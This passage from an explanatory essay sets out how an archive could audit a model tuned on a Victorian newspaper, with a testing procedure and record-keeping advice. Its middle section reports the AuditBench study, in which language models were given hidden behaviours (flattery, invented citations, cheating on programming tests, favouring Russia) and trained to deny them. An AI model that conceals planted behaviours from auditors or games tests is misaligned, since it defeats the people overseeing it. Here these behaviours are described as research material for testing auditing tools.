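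Richter and colleagues chose ε by measuring how far the scores moved when they changed the same model's sampling settings or added a few examples to the prompt. The record office could do the same and ignore any smaller change. But if the test raises no alarm, the change may still be larger than ε, because the 5% guarantee limits only false alarms and a small sample can easily miss a real shift. Richter and colleagues also say that the test isn't designed for changes confined to a few special prompts. No published work has applied any of these tests to a model tuned on historical text.

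### Checking the tools

When a method finds nothing, either the model has not changed in a way that matters or the method can't detect the change. The staff can distinguish these by planting a change and checking whether the method finds it. They could make ten copies of the training data, add a different habit to each, such as describing Irish labourers as idle or ending every report of a railway accident with a remark about the weather, and tune a model on each copy. They would then ask a colleague who doesn't know the habits to search for them.

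If the colleague found seven of the ten, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be 35% to 93%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better than assuming the method works. The staff should plant some habits in 20 of the 20,000 pairs and others in 200, to see how common a pattern has to be before anyone notices it. They should also keep these copies out of the reading room.

A second check guards against chance differences. The staff tune the *Mercury* model again on the same data with a different random seed and compare the two versions. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, changing only the seed produced a statistically significant difference in loss for one of two designs. Similarly, Singh found that the ranking of two compression methods reversed in five of eight comparisons when he changed only the random sample of calibration text.

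The model tuned on modern news provides a third check, provided it was tuned on the same number of pairs as the *Mercury* model, of similar length, with the same prompt format and settings. A change that appears only in the *Mercury* model, and does so with several seeds, may well come from the archive.

### How often auditors find planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses planted changes on a larger scale to compare auditing tools. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour.

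An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right, so the other nine could be false leads. These are some of the results:

| Tool given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
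| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model must continue as its own reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 22.2% of the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Asking a model to continue raw text worked for more than 80% of the models trained on documents, but helped much less with those trained on conversations. A model with continued pre-training on newspaper articles is more like the models trained on documents, while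 the *Mercury* model, which learned from pairs of prompts and replies, is more like those trained on conversations.

Tools that examine the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to reach the right answer even when it had good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles. Some tools also distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

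The record office can't use these percentages as its own detection rate. Its staff have an easier task because their model has not learned to hide anything. They also have the starting model and the training data, whereas none of the benchmark's tools compared a model with its earlier version. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours planted by narrow tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, and a newspaper's outlook is likely to be diffuse.

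### Whether expert reading is enough

These results support an objection to much of the work in this field, which is that the money would be better spent on reading more of the model's output. A record office wants to know whether the model's summaries are right. An archivist can read them, and a task test can turn her findings into a failure rate. The best auditing tools in AuditBench needed no access to the model's internals. A low TuCo or an uninformative list of features would not lower the failure rate.

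This is largely right for a finding aid. If readers can open the scanned article behind every answer, a tested error rate and a link to the page will protect them better than a crosscoder.

Reading a model's replies is less adequate for finding changes that nobody thought to test. Kempf and colleagues' comparison of replies missed a model's assumption about its user's gender, and the experts who judged answers for 1914 sometimes took the tuned model's answer for the authentic one. Internal methods can suggest where to look. With the sparse autoencoder, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, up from one. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 with either of two tools that only prompted the model, so this result supports using several methods rather than internal ones in particular. The ADL experiments give internal comparison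 stronger support, because the activation results helped an agent more than asking 50 questions did.

Expert reading also can't show where a behaviour came from. A historian who presents the *Mercury* model's opinions as evidence about Victorian Wexcombe has to show that those opinions came from the newspaper, and this requires an intervention such as retraining the model without certain articles. Going beyond expert reading is therefore much more justified when the model's behaviour is the evidence than when the model only helps someone find a page.

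### A procedure for the record office

Before running any tests, the staff write down what the model is for, what counts as a serious error and which results would stop its use. Deciding what counts as a serious error requires historical judgement. *Evaluating bias within an epistemological framework for AI-based research in the humanities* (Oberbichler and Petz) discusses Austrian court records from 1933 to 1938, in which officials attached moral, ethnic and political labels to the accused. Models trained to avoid discriminatory language may obscure the labels that the historian is studying. If the *Mercury* model changes "the disorderly classes" to "a crowd", a historian of policing loses evidence, though a family historian might not mind.

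The limits in this table are examples, and an archive would set its own.

| Step | What the staff run | What a good result permits them to claim | What stops or limits use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Compare file checksums; run an equality test on any converted copy | They found no sign that the readers' copy differs from the one they will test | The copies differ, so the staff must test the readers' copy itself |
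| 2. Task | Check 300 summaries of held-out articles, one per issue | With no serious errors, the rate on such articles is below about 1%, with 95% confidence | The upper bound is above the declared limit |
| 3. Need | Give the chat model the same articles and a good prompt | Tuning improved the summaries | No improvement, in which case the staff use the chat model |
| 4. Damage | Ask both models modern questions, with separate sets for invented facts and dangerous requests | Accuracy on such questions is within five points of the chat model's | A larger loss, or more harmful answers than the chat model gives |
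| 5. Search | Compare replies and activations, and run the same search on the ten planted copies | A search that found seven of ten planted habits found nothing else of concern | The search misses most of the planted habits, so its silence means little |
| 6. Confirmation | Test each suspected habit without the LoRA matrices, with other seeds and in the modern-news model | The tuning, and probably the archive, caused the habit | A confirmed habit that would mislead or insult readers |

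Doing the steps in this order saves work. If the chat model does as well with a prompt, the office doesn't need the tuning, and nobody has to search for its side effects. If step 2 fails because of inquests alone, the staff can exclude inquests and test the narrower use on new articles. If step 4 fails, they can restrict the model to questions about the *Mercury*, as long as they also test how reliably the restriction works. If the tuned model gives more harmful answers to dangerous requests, it should not be used in a public reading room, however good its summaries are. Step 4 should include questions with and without any label used in training, as the bird-name experiments suggest.

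If an archivist finds no serious errors, we could publish a notice like this one: "In a test of 300 *Mercury* articles from issues the model had not trained on, an archivist found no serious errors. We are 95% confident that the rate of serious errors on such articles is below 1%. We have not tested the model on other collections." A scholar who wants to claim that training on the *Mercury* made the model contemptuous of crowds needs to carry out step 6. To attribute the contempt to particular police-court reports, the scholar also needs to retrain the model without them.

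The staff's questions may differ from those readers ask, so the office will get its first results from real use only after it opens the model to readers. It could check a random sample of answers every month, with readers' consent. It should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the prompt or the software that runs the model.

### What to record

Other people can check these claims only if the record office keeps the evidence. Archivists use the word paradata for records of how somebody processed a document and with what tools. InterPARES Trust AI, an international research project running from 2021 to 2026, studies paradata. One of its aims is to determine the benefits and risks of using AI on records (Duranti, 2025, *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*). *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives* (Feliciati and Duranti, 2025) recommends documenting why,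 how and by whom a system was used, and with what results, throughout its use.

The amount of detail in the documentation can vary with the risk. AIIM's *Paradata* advises keeping thorough records for higher-risk applications, from design to use. A model that drafts descriptions for an archivist to correct needs less documentation than one that answers the public unsupervised. The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* also advise documenting before automating, as part of preparing a collection for AI.

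Oberbichler and Petz offer a framework for historical research. It covers criticism of the sources and the model, and evaluation of prompts and outputs, with a documentation sheet for recording decisions. In one of their projects, language models extract articles about the 1908 Messina earthquake from newspapers in several languages. The researchers compare the results with articles that people have marked, and check whether the models cut long articles short or correct scanning errors they were told to preserve. They also look for overconfidence, because users have no reason to check a model's output if it never indicates uncertainty.

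Their framework is for language models in general. For a tuned model, the record office would need to keep:

- the exact starting model, with its version, checksum and licence, and a copy of the weights if the licence allows
- the list of training articles, the transcriptions as they stood at the time, the method used to write the summaries, and anything left out
- the LoRA file, the training settings, the random seeds and the software versions
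- the test questions, how the staff chose them, both models' full replies and the settings that produced them
- the limits and margins, with the date on which the staff declared them
- the people who judged the replies, their instructions and their disagreements
- the planted habits, including those that the search missed, and any training runs the staff rejected

The full replies matter most for later checking. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found that none came with a margin declared in advance or with the individual answers for the tasks concerned. If the *Mercury* model's replies are kept, a historian who disagrees with the archivist about what counts as a serious error can mark the 300 summaries again and calculate a new bound, even after the model no longer runs.
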